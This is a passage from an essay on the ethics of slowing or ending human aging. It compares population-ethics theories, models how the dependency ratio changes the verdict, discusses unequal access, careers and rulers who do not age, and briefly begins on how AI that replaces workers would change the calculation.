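| Total | Better | Equal | 20% |
| Average per life | Better | Better | No limit |
| Average per person alive | Equal | Equal | No gain to lose |
| Critical level of 40 good years | Better | Better | 33% |
| Comparativist | Better | Better | 33% |
| Strict person-affecting | Better | Better | No limit |
| Prioritarian (square root) | Better | Worse | 11% |

In the prioritarian row, a life of 80 years scores 8.94 and a life of 100 years scores 10, so about 89 of the longer lives are as good as 100 of the shorter ones. In the comparativist row, a lost year counts as much as a lived one. That row and the strict person-affecting row both assume that the people who live to 100 would have existed anyway.

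Kuruc and Manley are right that, when the number of people stays the same, adding good years to lives makes the world better on nearly every theory, including the one that Lewis used against life extension. The exception is the theory that judges the world by average wellbeing per person alive. Adding good years doesn't raise that average unless the years get better, just as income per head doesn't rise because people live longer. Kuruc and Manley reply that supporters of the average view mean to average over whole lives. Otherwise, a world in which people came into existence, enjoyed a few happy hours and vanished would be as good as one in which they lived equally happily for a century. They raise a similar problem for theories that set a critical level of wellbeing for each moment of life. On these theories, an extra year could be good for the person who lives it and harm nobody, yet still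 make the world worse because it fell below the critical level.

Kuruc and Manley also consider views that give extra weight to lives that are bad overall. They compare a life to a hand of playing cards in which diamonds count as negative and the other suits as positive. A hand of two cards can easily be negative, but a hand of 30 almost never is. If most experiences are good, a longer life is likewise less likely to be bad overall. The comparison assumes that good and bad years come more or less at random. For someone with untreated chronic pain, or someone living under a brutal regime, one bad year makes the next more likely, and a longer life may just contain more bad years. Delaying aging would help mainly because it postpones some of the most common causes of misery, such as dementia.

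The person-affecting rows are less certain than they look. Any large change in medicine or policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed without it, as Kuruc and Manley acknowledge. Some philosophers respond by matching each person in one future with a counterpart in the other, and counting people as new only if one future has more people than the other. Without this or a similar method, a strict person-affecting view counts only the benefits to people who are already alive or will be born whatever we do. A treatment would reach billions of these people if it arrived in 2035 but almost none if it arrived in 2150, in which case strict person-affecting views would give little reason to work on it now.

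So the disagreement depends largely on how many births longer lives would prevent. If aging were delayed, the largest acceptable loss would be about one birth in nine on the square-root view, one in five on the total view and one in three on the critical-level view. If aging ended altogether and people lived for 1,000 good years on average, the limit would rise to 92 percent of births on the total view and 72 percent on the square-root view. But keeping the population at its present size would require births to fall by exactly 92 percent, because each person would take up the space of twelve and a half present lives. On the square-root view, that would make a world without aging worse than the present one unless its years were much better than ours.

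### Whether a treatment would prevent births

*Aging research and population ethics*, an essay by Ascani, argues that research on aging would prevent few births or none. Ascani thinks that if aging is going to be defeated, it will probably happen in this century or the next, and that research done now mainly brings the date forward. The effect on births therefore depends on how people decide to have children during that period, rather than in a distant future where humanity has filled all the available space and every long life keeps someone else from being born. Birth rates have been falling as people get richer, so a lack of resources isn't what keeps families small, and keeping older people alive would not make them smaller. Longer lives might lead to more births if women could have children for more years.

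If this is right, the total view gives more reason to hurry than a view that counts only existing people, because any extra children would be a further benefit. Ascani estimates that aging kills about 36.5 million people a year, each of whom could otherwise have lived roughly another 1,000 years. Ending aging one year sooner would then add about 36 billion years of life, not counting any additional births.

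Current evidence supports Ascani's view for the next few decades. In a country where schools are empty for lack of children, a 90-year-old isn't taking anyone's place. But falling birth rates show only that poverty isn't the main limit on family size today. If aging ended and birth rates recovered, crowding could still lead governments to restrict births.

Births could also fall without anyone having fewer children. People who expect to live to 100 and stay fertile for longer may wait before starting a family. Suppose that women who now have two children at 30 had two at 40 instead. Each generation would be as large as before, but a new one would arrive every 40 years instead of every 30, so a quarter fewer people would be born each century. This is more than the one-in-five drop that delayed aging could offset on the total view. The effect matters less where women have fewer than two children.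 A population shrinking toward zero has a limited number of people still to come, so later births change when they live but not how many there are.

On the total view, preventing human extinction could be a higher priority than aging research, even if ending aging would bring a large benefit, because it could protect far more future lives, most of which might be long anyway. On person-affecting views, that advantage largely disappears, along with the value of raising birth rates. Kuruc and Manley see it as a strength of delaying aging that it keeps much of its value whether or not creating new people is good in itself. Delaying aging should therefore appeal to someone unsure which theory is right, as long as the treatment comes soon enough to help people who would exist anyway.

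Lewis doubts that there would be room for both longer lives and new children for long. If shorter lives are a better use of a limited stock of years, a society that stopped aging would misuse those years for as long as it lasted, and the early gains would be tiny by comparison. How much this objection matters depends on whether our choices affect if aging ends or only when. If someone will eventually find a cure whatever we do, people in the distant future will live long lives anyway. Finding it ten years sooner would mainly help the people who would otherwise have died of old age in those ten years, while there was still plenty of room for children.

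## How the moral verdict depends on the dependency ratio

Theories of population ethics are easiest to compare when every year of life is equally good. But longer lives would change how good a year is by changing how many people each worker supports, and therefore everyone's income. Even a small change in the quality of an average year can matter a lot, as an argument by Peter Singer shows.

### Singer's case against a longevity drug

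In 1991 Singer imagined a drug that has no effect until middle age and then slows aging so much that people live to about 150 instead of 75. In the extra years they have the health of someone in their sixties or seventies today, and life has lost some of its freshness. They enjoy these years, but a little less than the earlier ones. Singer also assumed that the planet can support only a certain number of people at once, so only half as many people can be born if everyone takes the drug. Wareham (2012), in *Towards Longer Lives*, a doctoral thesis on drugs that might slow aging, sets out the argument in four steps:

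1. If people live much longer, fewer people will be born over time.
2. Fewer people over time will have less well-being in total.
3. We should maximize the total well-being of present and future people.
4. So we should prevent large increases in lifespan.

The second step works only because the extra years are less good. Suppose each of the first 75 years is worth 1 and each later year is worth 0.8. Over 150 years, two successive 75-year lives would contain 150 units of well-being, while one 150-year life would contain 75 + 60 = 135. The drug therefore lowers total well-being by 10 percent and lowers the average well-being of the people alive at any moment from 1 to 0.9, but it raises the well-being in an average life from 75 to 135.

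The philosopher Russell Blackford finds Singer's conclusion paradoxical. In *Double your life span* (2007), he points out that everyone who takes the drug is better off than they would have been without it, so there is nobody to feel sorry for. In an essay for IEET (2009), he proposes that we try to produce the most fortunate lives, even if that means less happiness in total.

Blackford (2010) also imagines a benevolent deity who can create either a billion people with a happiness of 6 out of 10 or six billion with a happiness of 1.5. The larger world contains 50% more total happiness, but Blackford thinks the deity should choose the smaller one. This is a good objection to the total view, but it doesn't quite apply to Singer's drug. People in the deity's smaller world are happier at every moment, whereas the drug makes the average moment slightly worse and improves lives only by making them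 longer.

Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, instead rejects Singer's assumption about the later years. Surveys suggest that people are happiest late in life, and Walker sees no reason for this to change if they lived much longer. He also expects the happiest people to be the most likely to take the drug. But surveys of 70-year-olds are weak evidence about 130-year-olds, and this selection effect would disappear if everyone took the drug.

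Singer has since written more favorably about research on aging. His article *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?* (The Moscow Times, 2012) suggests that keeping people youthful would reduce the number of old people who depend on the young. It also gives a reason to prefer fewer, longer lives: only people who are born can know what death takes from them. The total view gives this reason no weight, because it counts the good years a never-born person would have had as just as great a loss. Blackford (2013), in *Peter Singer on anti-aging research*, was unsure whether Singer had changed his mind or just wanted to encourage debate.

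### Too many people at once or too few over time

Wareham distinguishes two population problems that longer lives could cause. Too many people might be alive at one time, leaving less for each of them, or too few people might ever live, which would lower total well-being. Limiting births to prevent the first problem can cause the second, which is the subject of Singer's argument.

Wareham applies it to a milder drug, which lets people live to 100 instead of 80 and stay healthy until 80 instead of 65. Their final decline lasts 20 years instead of 15, so the drug is slightly less favorable than the delayed-aging case. If a year of decline is worth half a healthy year, a life is worth 90 healthy years with the drug and 72.5 without it. In a population that stays at a million, 400 years would hold five generations of the shorter lives or four of the longer ones, for a total of 362.5 million healthy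 years without the drug and 360 million with it.

The total number of healthy years is less than 1 percent lower with the drug, and Wareham thinks such a narrow margin is no basis for a strong objection. He adds that the drug would produce 5.5 million more healthy years if the years of decline were worth 0.6, but he applies that value only to people who take the drug. With 0.6 in both cases, the total is still lower with the drug, at 368 million compared with 370 million without it. Wareham has a reason to treat the two cases differently, because people are usually sickest in the last year or so of life, which is a smaller part of a 20-year decline than of a shorter one. If a year of decline is worth 0.5 without the drug, it has to be worth only a little over 0.53 with the drug for the drug to produce more healthy years.

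These totals leave out income. Wareham calculates separately that people who live to 100 and work from 20 to 80 spend 60 percent of their lives working, compared with about 56 percent now. If output per worker stayed the same, income per head would rise by nearly 7 percent, which would make every year of life a little better, including childhood and old age. To find out whether this changes the result, we need a way to compare income with length of life.

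### A model of income and length of life

The following model is only an illustration. It assumes that income per head is proportional to the worker share and equals 1 in the baseline, and that a year of life at income y has a well-being of

u = ln(y/0.2)

Because of the logarithm, doubling someone's income adds about 0.69 to their well-being each year, however rich they are. At an income of 0.2, a year is neither good nor bad to live. The well-being of a whole life is the well-being of a year multiplied by the number of years lived.

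| Case | Income per head | Well-being per year | Well-being per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.61 | 129 |
| Added frail years | 0.80 | 1.39 | 139 |
| Delayed aging | 1.16 | 1.75 | 175 |
| No aging | 1.74 | 2.16 | 2,165 |

With these numbers, an extra year of life in the baseline is worth about 1.6 years' income. Kuruc and Manley value a healthy year at roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times what an American spends in a year, so this is near the low end of their range. The model ignores illness for now and assumes that everyone has the same income.

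Added frail years make the average year of life 14 percent worse but each life 8 percent better overall. Total well-being therefore rises if the number of births stays the same, but falls if the population size stays the same, because longer lives then leave room for fewer births. The average view also gives two answers, since frail years raise average well-being per life but lower it per person alive at any time.

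Delayed aging makes both years of life and whole lives better. Even if the population stays fixed, higher income makes delayed aging 9 percent better on the total view. The next table shows the change in value from the baseline on five views. These include the critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed amount for each life, and a prioritarian view that takes the square root of each person's lifetime well-being.

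| View | Frail years, same births | Frail years, same number alive | Delayed aging, same births | Delayed aging, same number alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +8% | −14% | +36% | +9% |
| Average per life | +8% | +8% | +36% | +36% |
| Average per person alive | −14% | −14% | +9% | +9% |
| Critical level of 40 good years | +15% | −8% | +72% | +38% |
| Prioritarian (square root) | +4% | −17% | +17% | −7% |

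Income also changes the result for Wareham's drug. If people work until 80, their higher income makes an average year about 4 percent better, which outweighs the drug's disadvantage of less than 1 percent. If they still retire at 65, the drug lowers total well-being by about 14 percent. The break-even retirement age is just under 77, so in this example the total view supports the drug only if the ratio of dependents to workers is low enough.

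Singer's drug would be harder to justify. If each year after 75 is worth 20 percent less than an earlier year at the same income, income per head has to rise by about 20 percent to make up for it. People who now work from 20 to 65 would have to work until about 128, with the health of someone in their sixties or seventies.

The dependency ratio matters most if aging ends completely. If healthy people keep working, an average year is about 35 percent better than in the baseline, so the total view would favor ending aging even if boredom made each year up to a quarter less good. But if everyone retired for good at 65, income per head would fall to about 8 percent of its baseline level. In the model, life would then have negative value, and a 1,000-year life would be much worse than an 80-year one. People would presumably go back to work long before income fell that far.

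### A society near subsistence

In the model so far, baseline income is five times the level at which life stops being good. With 0.7 in place of 0.2 in the formula, the model describes a much poorer society, where a 30 percent fall in income would make the average life no longer worth living. A baseline life there has a well-being of 28.5. Adding 20 frail years lowers it to 13.4, while delaying aging raises it to 50.1.

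A 20 percent fall in income lowers everyone's well-being by 0.22 units a year in both societies, or about 18 units over the first 80 years of life. In the richer society, the 20 extra years add about 28 units, which more than makes up for the loss. In the poorer one, they add less than 3. Frail years make lives better overall only if baseline income is more than about three times the level at which life is neutral.

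In the poorer society, added frail years are a loss and delayed aging is a gain on all five views in the table, whether the number of births or the number of people alive stays the same. Even on the square-root view, delayed aging is a gain of 6 percent, although it is a loss in the richer society if the number alive is fixed. The ratio makes more difference to poor people because they have less well-being to lose before their lives become barely worth living.

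### When each person gains and everyone loses

Blackford says that taking Singer's drug is not a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone acts in their own interest and all end up worse off. That is true if one person's longer life doesn't burden other people. But added frail years do burden others, because workers have to support more people.

Suppose everyone in the society near subsistence shares income equally. If nobody takes a treatment that adds frail years, each life has a well-being of 28.5. If only one person took it, that person would get 35.7, because one extra dependent would hardly affect average income. If everybody takes it, each life falls to 13.4, but someone who refused while everybody else took it would have only 10.7. Each person does better by taking the treatment whatever the others do, but when everyone takes it, they all have less than half the well-being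 they would have if nobody did.

In the richer society, everyone taking the treatment raises each life from 129 to 139, so there is no such conflict. Illness can create one. Let d be the well-being that a person loses in each year of illness. People are ill for 15 years in the baseline and 35 with added frail years, so the two lives are equally good when

128.8 − 15d = 138.6 − 35d

This gives a d of about 0.49, equivalent to losing 39 percent of one's income. If illness is worse than that, added frail years make lives worse overall. But a year of illness is still worth living for the person who has it as long as d is below 1.39. When d is between 0.49 and 1.39, each person has a reason to want the extra years, even though everyone would be better off if nobody got them.

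If a year of decline is worth half a healthy year, as Wareham assumes, d is about 0.7, well inside this range. The treatment would then lower average lifetime well-being from 118 to 114. That makes the case for adding frail years weak even in a rich society where births stay the same. Delayed aging doesn't have this problem, because people are ill for no longer than before and have higher incomes.

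The conflict arises because people share the cost of each other's extra years. If they had to save for those years themselves, each person would take the treatment only if they preferred a longer life on a smaller yearly income. But this rule would be harsh on people who couldn't save enough, and most societies would want to support them anyway.

### How long people would have to work

Suppose people live to 100, and ignore illness again. The table shows how late people would have to retire under each view for the longer lives to improve on the baseline. If the number of births is the same, the critical-level and prioritarian views have the same break-even retirement ages as the total view.

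| View | Richer society | Near subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| Total, same births | 61 | 72 |
| Total, same number alive | 76 | 76 |
| Average per life | 61 | 72 |
| Average per person alive | 76 | 76 |
| Critical level of 40 good years, same number alive | 68 | 74 |
| Prioritarian (square root), same number alive | No age is high enough | 81 |

If people might retire anywhere between 65 and 85, the verdict depends on the dependency ratio whenever the break-even retirement age falls in that range. On the total view with the number alive fixed, longer lives are an improvement if people work until 77 and a loss if they stop at 75. With births fixed in the richer society, longer lives are better even if everyone retires at 65, and working longer only increases the gain, from 8 percent with retirement at 65 to 36 percent at 85.

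In the richer society, if the number of people alive is fixed, the square-root view rejects longer lives whatever the retirement age. Income per head would have to rise by 50 percent, which would require 84 percent of the population to work. But if people live to 100, a fifth of them are under 20, so only 80 percent would work even if nobody retired. A better dependency ratio therefore might not answer Lewis's prioritarian argument against life extension. Kuruc and Manley estimate a 50 percent rise in income, but half of it comes from a larger population, and here the population is fixed.

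Because birth rates are low, it is more realistic to assume that longer lives won't change the number of births over the next few decades, at least in rich countries. In that case, the dependency ratio would probably affect how good longer lives are more than whether they are good, unless the added years were very unhealthy. Over the long run, or wherever crowding limits births, whether longer lives are good could depend on the retirement age.

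Strict person-affecting views count only people already alive, many of whom are old when a treatment arrives. In the richer society, a healthy 65-year-old given 20 more frail years would gain at least 28 units of well-being from them and lose at most about 3 from lower income during the 15 years they would have lived anyway. A newborn would gain the same 28 but lose about 18, because they would live their whole life at the lower income. Strict person-affecting views therefore make frail years look better than they would be for later generations.

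### Views that set the ratio aside

Some arguments for longer lives don't depend on how many people work. Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, base theirs on autonomy, self-ownership and the value of life itself, which they say doesn't depend on a person's productivity. They think withholding treatment to keep the population stable would treat existing people as tools of policy. Like Harris, they would rather limit births than let the living die.

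This explains why a retired person's life matters as much as a worker's, but the ratio is still relevant. Han and de Magalhães assume that research will extend healthy life, which leaves out the case in which the ratio does most harm, where the added years are frail. The workers who would then have to support more people would be existing people too, and their autonomy would also matter. Someone could also accept a right to take a treatment and still want the pension age to rise, because that right doesn't include having other people pay for a longer retirement.

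Farrelly (2014), in *Empirical Ethics and the Duty to Extend the "Biological Warranty Period"*, uses one of Singer's principles to argue against Singer's conclusion. Farrelly argues that if we have a duty to prevent bad things from happening, we have a duty to slow aging, because aging causes so much disease. He distinguishes a concern, which is a reason against doing something, from an objection, which is strong enough to outweigh the reasons in favor. He treats population growth as a concern. A worse dependency ratio would usually be a concern too, but in a society near subsistence it could become an objection.

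The dependency ratio may matter more for people who think that a full life gains nothing from extra years. If MacLean is right that it doesn't, the benefits of delayed aging would have to come from its effects on the rest of life, including the 16 percent rise in income and the extra help that healthy older people could give their families. Added years of frailty would bring no such benefits, and would make everyone poorer without making anyone's life more valuable.

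## Unequal access and entrenched power

Rich people would probably get a treatment for aging first, and people who stayed healthy longer could keep their jobs, fortunes and political offices longer. Both could make other people worse off even while average income and well-being rose.

### Who would get the extra years

Lifespans are already very unequal. United Nations estimates put life expectancy near 85 in Japan and 55 in Nigeria and Chad. Gaps within rich countries are smaller but still large. *Life Extension and Civic Virtue* (Blake, 2025) cites a US Senate committee report that working-class Americans can expect to die at least seven years earlier than wealthy ones. Even in the Netherlands, a fairly equal country, disadvantaged people live eight years less than better-off people and spend 23 more years with a chronic disease, according to *Age, Aging, and Social Justice* (Baars, 2024).

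If wealthy Americans alone delayed their aging by 20 years, a seven-year gap in lifespan would grow to 27 years. Green, in *Radical Life Extension*, points out that very rich people are funding the research and would be the first to benefit, and perhaps the only ones. The review *Aging reimagined* adds that affluent people already have better access to ways of living longer.

In the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer*, John Davis says he thinks it is already unjust that better health care lets rich people outlive poor people. He thinks it would be far more unjust if rich people outlived poor people by decades or centuries, since the rich would also have more time to build on their other advantages.

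Public pensions could make this worse. Suppose a fifth of the baseline population gets the treatment and lives to 100, which raises the average lifespan by four years. If the government raises the pension age by two-thirds of that gain, everyone retires 2.7 years later. People without the treatment still die at 80, so they lose nearly a fifth of their 15 years of retirement. If the pension age stays at 65, treated people draw pensions for 35 years, partly funded by workers who won't live that long. A fair system would need a later pension age for people who had taken the treatment.

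Blake worries about the effect of unequal access on democracy. Citizens sometimes have to accept less than they could get because they take each other's interests seriously, and Blake thinks this is easier when their lives follow a similar course. Turning 50 means much the same to rich and poor people. If rich people expected to live to 160 and poor people to 80, it would come early in one life and late in the other. Blake also cites evidence that wealthy people are already prone to blame poverty on the failings of the poor, or even on biology, and a real biological difference could strengthen that habit. Blake doesn't consider this a decisive reason to condemn life extension. The worry is plausible for a gap of 80 years but less so for one of 20, because people who live to 80 and people who live to 100 would still study, marry and raise children at similar ages.

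### Whether to withhold the treatment

One response is to ban life extension until everyone can have it. Davis's earlier paper *Collective suttee* (2004) names this policy after the killing of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, because it would stop some people from outliving the rest. Davis argues that a ban would take decades or centuries of life from people who could afford the treatment, and that the burdens it would spare everyone else are probably too small to justify that.

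One of those burdens is that a treatment for aging can make death worse for people who don't get it. Davis follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan in thinking that death is worse the more years it takes from someone. Suppose you die at 80 and would otherwise have reached 90, while people in a richer neighborhood get the treatment and live to 190. You might have lost ten years or 110. Davis suggests multiplying the extra 100 years by your chance of getting them. If that chance was 20 percent, your death took 10 + 20 = 30 years from you, rather than the 10 it would have taken if nobody had invented the treatment.

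We can use this measure to test Davis's own reply. Suppose the treatment adds G years and everyone has the same chance, p, of getting it. Averaged over the whole population,

gain = pG

burden = p(1 − p)G

The burden is always smaller than the gain, but only slightly smaller if few people get the treatment. If 1 percent of people gain 100 years each, the average gain is one year and the average burden is 0.99. So Davis's reply is convincing if we compare one person's 100 years with another's single year, but much less so if we add up everyone's burdens and count them in full. But there is a good reason not to count them in full, because people who miss out still live as long as they would have anyway, which is surely much better than losing a year. The measure also oddly implies that the poorest people, who never had any chance of getting the treatment, bear no burden.

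Another argument against a ban is the leveling-down objection, which Davis takes from the philosopher Richard Arneson. On this view, it is unjust to make people equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. For example, there are too few organs for everyone who needs a transplant, but no one wants to ban transplants. The objection is weaker if rich people's longer lives harm others, as in the pension example, because a ban would then make some people better off. But fairer pension rules would prevent that harm without denying anyone a longer life.

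Davis concludes that society has to subsidize the treatment as far as it can afford to. Masny goes further in *Healthspan extension, completeness of life and justice*, arguing that justice requires us to develop it and offer it to everyone. On this view, everyone should have enough opportunity for a complete life, which includes achievement, love, contributing to society, recognition and pleasure. Poor people often have to choose between these. Someone who can't afford childcare may have to choose between getting a degree and having a child, but with 20 more healthy and fertile years they could do one after the other. Masny opposes a means test because it would stigmatize people who took the treatment and discourage others from applying.

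Masny's argument gives disadvantaged people the strongest claim to the treatment, but how much they would gain depends on what they could do with the extra years. Masny mentions warehouse workers who move items from one container to another and have little chance to achieve anything at work. If a higher pension age kept them in that job for another 20 years, they would gain much less than someone who could afford to retrain.

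### How quickly treatments spread

Kuruc and Manley point out that access to sanitation is also unequal, and that giving it up for that reason would be absurd. A treatment for aging would probably reach rich people first whenever it arrived, so they argue that inventing it sooner would get it to both rich and poor people earlier.

That is true if the delay between rich and poor stays the same. Suppose poor countries get the treatment 20 years after rich ones, when the patents expire. Inventing it in 2040 rather than 2060 would then get it to everyone 20 years sooner. But if poor countries have to wait until they can afford enough clinics, they might get it in 2080 either way. The earlier invention would then help only the rich, and the period of unequal access would last 40 years instead of 20. Poor people would be no worse off than with the later invention, unless the longer-lived rich used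 the time to gain power over them.

Kuruc and Manley also expect insurers and national health programs in rich countries to subsidize the treatment because it would save them money. This argument is more convincing for a public system that covers people for life than for a private American insurer. Most of the savings would come after 65, when Medicare has taken over, so a company that paid for a 45-year-old's treatment would mainly save the government money. Even the government might spend more in total, as in the Goldman simulation.

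Past treatments have spread at very different speeds. Combination drugs for HIV transformed care in rich countries from 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year. Generic versions cost a few hundred dollars by 2001, but five years later most Africans who needed the drugs still went without. Covid vaccines spread faster. Chile and Uruguay overtook the United States in vaccination rates in 2021, the first full year of vaccination, although fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose by the end of that year. Access can be unequal within a rich country too, even when insurers have a reason to pay for prevention. Diabetes can lead to expensive complications, yet Blake notes that wealthier Americans have better access to GLP-1 drugs, a newer class of diabetes medicine.

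This history supports Kuruc and Manley's claim that gains in health reach poor countries sooner than gains in income, but it also suggests that many people could die waiting. A cheap pill might reach most of the world within a decade or two, but a therapy that needed specialist clinics would take much longer. The delay would especially harm the world's poorest people, who often live by manual labor and have no pension or health care when their bodies fail. Kuruc and Manley argue that aging hits them hardest, so they would gain the most from treatment.

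### Careers behind people who don't retire

Longer careers lower the dependency ratio, but they also keep people in the best jobs for longer. *The Age Divide in the American Workplace* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2026) uses survey data on full-time private-sector employees from 1976 to 2024. Workers over 50 earned about 35 percent more per week than workers under 30 in the late 1970s and 47 percent more in 2024, even though competition among a growing number of older workers should have lowered their relative pay. They were also more likely to hold a well-paid management job, and that gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 8.3 even as such jobs became more common.

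These trends alone don't prove that older workers held younger ones back. Jobs that call for open-ended judgment grew from 6 percent of employment in 1960 to more than a third in 2018, which would have favored experienced people anyway. Studies of delayed retirement are better evidence:

- In Italy, Bianchi, Paradisi and colleagues studied an unexpected pension reform that kept older employees at work. Their younger colleagues got fewer promotions and smaller raises, but only in firms with little room to expand.
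- In the United States, Paul Mohnen compared local labor markets between 1980 and 2017. Where fewer older people retired, young people were less likely to get managerial jobs and more likely to start in low-skilled ones.
- In the Netherlands, Ferrari and colleagues found that firms put off hiring when the government raised the pension age. Cuts in other workers' hours and earnings offset almost all the extra hours that older employees worked.

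The Dutch result is unlikely to hold for a whole economy in the long run. A firm may have a fixed number of posts in the year after a reform, but over decades the number of jobs in a country tends to grow with its workforce. If the result did hold, delayed aging would bring little of the extra income expected from longer careers. Kuruc and Manley consider it zero-sum thinking to suppose that older people who live longer must be taking something from the young, who would eventually live longer too.

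The transition could still be hard on young people. Suppose one job in ten is a senior post, and people get these posts at 45 and keep them until they retire. With a million births a year, the baseline has 4.5 million senior posts, and 225,000 of them fall vacant each year. If aging is then delayed for everyone, nobody retires for 20 years. The workforce grows by a million a year, which creates 100,000 new senior posts, so openings fall by more than half overall, and companies that cannot grow have none.

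Once the population has settled, there are 6.5 million senior posts. The same share of each generation can reach one, but at about 56 instead of 45, which is equally far through a longer career, and people then keep the post for longer. But Bianchi and Paradisi point out that young workers can't easily borrow against future wages to buy a home or start a family. People who already held senior posts when the treatment arrived would gain the most, because they got them at 45 and could keep them until 85. The blog post *Life Extension and Distributive Justice* (2013) asks whether it is fair for age groups to have different access to opportunities. Unequal access seems fairer when everyone eventually gets the same turn, which would not happen during the transition.

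Delayed aging might also create some openings. Bianchi and Paradisi cite research attributing a third to a half of the fall in American startup rates to slower workforce growth. In the example, the workforce grows by about 2 percent a year for 20 years, which could reverse part of that fall. The effect would be weaker if the additional workers were mostly 70-year-olds staying in their jobs.

Without aging, the problem would be much worse. If people left senior posts only when they died, 0.1 percent of the posts would fall vacant each year, compared with 5 percent in the baseline.

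### One funeral at a time

According to an old saying, science advances one funeral at a time. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues tested this in 2019 by studying life-science fields after an eminent researcher died early. The researcher's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were especially likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

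Kuruc and Manley reply that a larger and richer population would have more research posts. But as with senior jobs in general, more posts don't mean more openings if people hold them for longer. They also argue that aging makes scientists less flexible, so a treatment would keep older scientists open to new ideas. Aging probably does have this effect on some 75-year-olds. But the researchers in the study died early, and many must still have been mentally sharp. If outsiders stayed away because of a leader's influence over a field, keeping the leader's brain young would not remove that influence.

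Kuruc and Manley's best reply is that science also loses a great deal when people die. The mathematician John von Neumann died in his early fifties, and they think he might otherwise have worked for another 20 years. The study shows that fields change direction after a death and that the new work is often good, but it doesn't show that science as a whole would be better off if its leaders died sooner. If aging were delayed, the gain from longer careers could easily outweigh the loss from slower renewal. This is less certain if the same person could dominate a field for centuries, although younger scientists could respond by starting new fields.

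Moral and political views might also change more slowly. Green suggests that if people born 500 or 1,000 years ago were still alive, slavery and votes for women would still be unresolved questions. In a settled population without aging, about 60 percent of people would be over 500. In *Eros and Thanatos* (Cato Unbound, 2007), the political scientist Diana Schaub raises the prospect of living under the baby boomers forever.

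People do change their minds, however. American support for same-sex marriage rose within every generation, far too quickly for deaths and births to explain most of the change. Kuruc and Manley also expect longer-lived voters to care more about problems such as rising sea levels, because those voters would live to see the results. They cite evidence that people who expect to live longer give up more now for their future. So longer lives could make voters slower to accept new ideas but more willing to plan ahead.

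### Rulers who don't die of old age

Schaub also worries about countries that now have to wait for a tyrant to die, according to Cato Unbound's *The Distaste that Dare Not Speak Its Name* (2007). Kuruc and Manley agree that another 20 healthy years for Stalin would almost certainly have been bad for the world. But they cite research by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, and by Sarah Hummel, showing that when dictators die naturally in office, democracy almost never follows and the regime rarely even falls. A dictator's death in office has virtually no correlation with a country's long-term prospects for better government.

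These findings count against the hope that a dictator's death will bring democracy, but a regime can outlast its dictator and still become much less brutal. Stalin's successors kept the one-party state but released large numbers of political prisoners. Most of that improvement would not show up in a study of democratization.

The evidence also comes from a world in which everyone knows the ruler will die. Officials can prepare for a succession, and ambitious rivals can wait for it. If rulers didn't age, some of those rivals might attempt a coup instead, so dictators could face more danger from their own supporters.

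How much longer they would rule depends on how secure they are. The table shows the average time in power for someone who takes over at 50, using invented yearly risks of overthrow.

| Yearly risk of overthrow | Baseline | Delayed aging | No aging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 years | 9.9 years | 9.9 years |
| 2% | 23 years | 32 years | 48 years |
| 0.5% | 28 years | 44 years | 167 years |

If aging ended, the most secure dictators would gain the most time in power, and they are the ones their subjects have the least chance of removing before old age kills them. Aging hardly matters for an insecure dictator, because someone will probably remove them long before they grow old.

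Kuruc and Manley argue that economic growth does more for political freedom than dictators' deaths do. They expect delayed aging to raise income per head by 50 percent, and this gain to outweigh any harm from longer reigns. A rise of 30 to 35 percent is more plausible, which weakens the argument somewhat. Their evidence is also in tension with their conclusion, because the one positive link between a leader's death and later liberalization appeared only in economically developed countries. If longer lives made more countries rich, postponing a ruler's death might do more harm than it would now.

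### Making room without early deaths

Employers could force people to retire at a fixed age, which the United States has banned for most jobs since 1986. Bianchi and Paradisi oppose mandatory retirement because people differ in health, ability and savings. It would also undo the main economic benefit of delayed aging, a larger share of people at work. Voluntary buyouts are gentler, but the most capable employees are often the ones who accept them. Subsidies for hiring young people have raised youth employment in Sweden, though in firms that aren't growing they may push older workers out. Bianchi and Paradisi prefer training and mentoring, which would prepare young people for senior jobs but wouldn't create vacancies.

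Term limits would create vacancies without forcing anyone to stop working. If people could hold a senior post for only ten years, the 6.5 million senior posts in the delayed-aging example would produce 650,000 openings a year, almost three times as many as in the baseline. Former managers could return to ordinary jobs, start companies or train their successors, so the dependency ratio would not have to rise. Organizations would lose some good leaders too early, which matters most in jobs that take many years to learn.

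If aging ended, life appointments would need term limits most urgently. The US Supreme Court has nine judges, and at a yearly death risk of 0.1 percent, one would die about every 111 years. Terms of 18 years would open a seat every two years. Term limits are less useful against dictators, who can often abolish them, as China did for its presidency in 2018.

Large fortunes raise a similar problem, because governments often tax them only when the owner dies. A tax on people who extend their lives would raise money for subsidies, but if it were a flat charge, it could put the treatment out of reach for people who could only just afford it. A wealth tax would fall more heavily on the richest people.

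If parents are 30 years older than their children and everyone lives to 80, a family fortune passes to the next generation every 30 years. A 40 percent inheritance tax then takes as much over time as an annual wealth tax of about 1.7 percent. If delayed aging extended lives to 100, people would inherit at 70 instead of 50, but the tax would take the same share in the long run because deaths in successive generations would still be 30 years apart. Without aging, the average fortune would stay with its owner for 1,000 years, and the inheritance tax would raise only about 0.04 percent of private wealth a year. Replacing the lost revenue with an annual wealth tax of 1.7 percent would use up most of a 2 percent real return. If that tax covered ordinary savings as well as large fortunes, few people could live on interest for centuries, and more would have to keep working.

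## How artificial intelligence changes the calculation

Longer lives can make a society poorer because retired people still need food, housing and care, which workers have to provide. If machines did that work, the number of people with jobs would matter less. Some people who build AI also expect it to end aging, perhaps within decades. But the same AI might cause a catastrophe, so people would have to decide how much risk to accept for longer lives.

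### When machines do the work

Suppose that machines can do any job a person can, and that we count them in units that each replace one worker. Output is then

Y = K^α(L + M)^(1 − α)

Here K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is the number of human workers, M is the number of machine workers, and α is ordinary capital's share of income, about a third. If K grows in proportion to L + M, income per person is proportional to s + m, where s is the share of the population that works and m is the number of machine workers per person.

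The table shows how much each case would change income per head, compared with a baseline population that has the same number of machines per person.

| Case | No machine workers | One per person | Ten per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added frail years | −20% | −7% | −1% |
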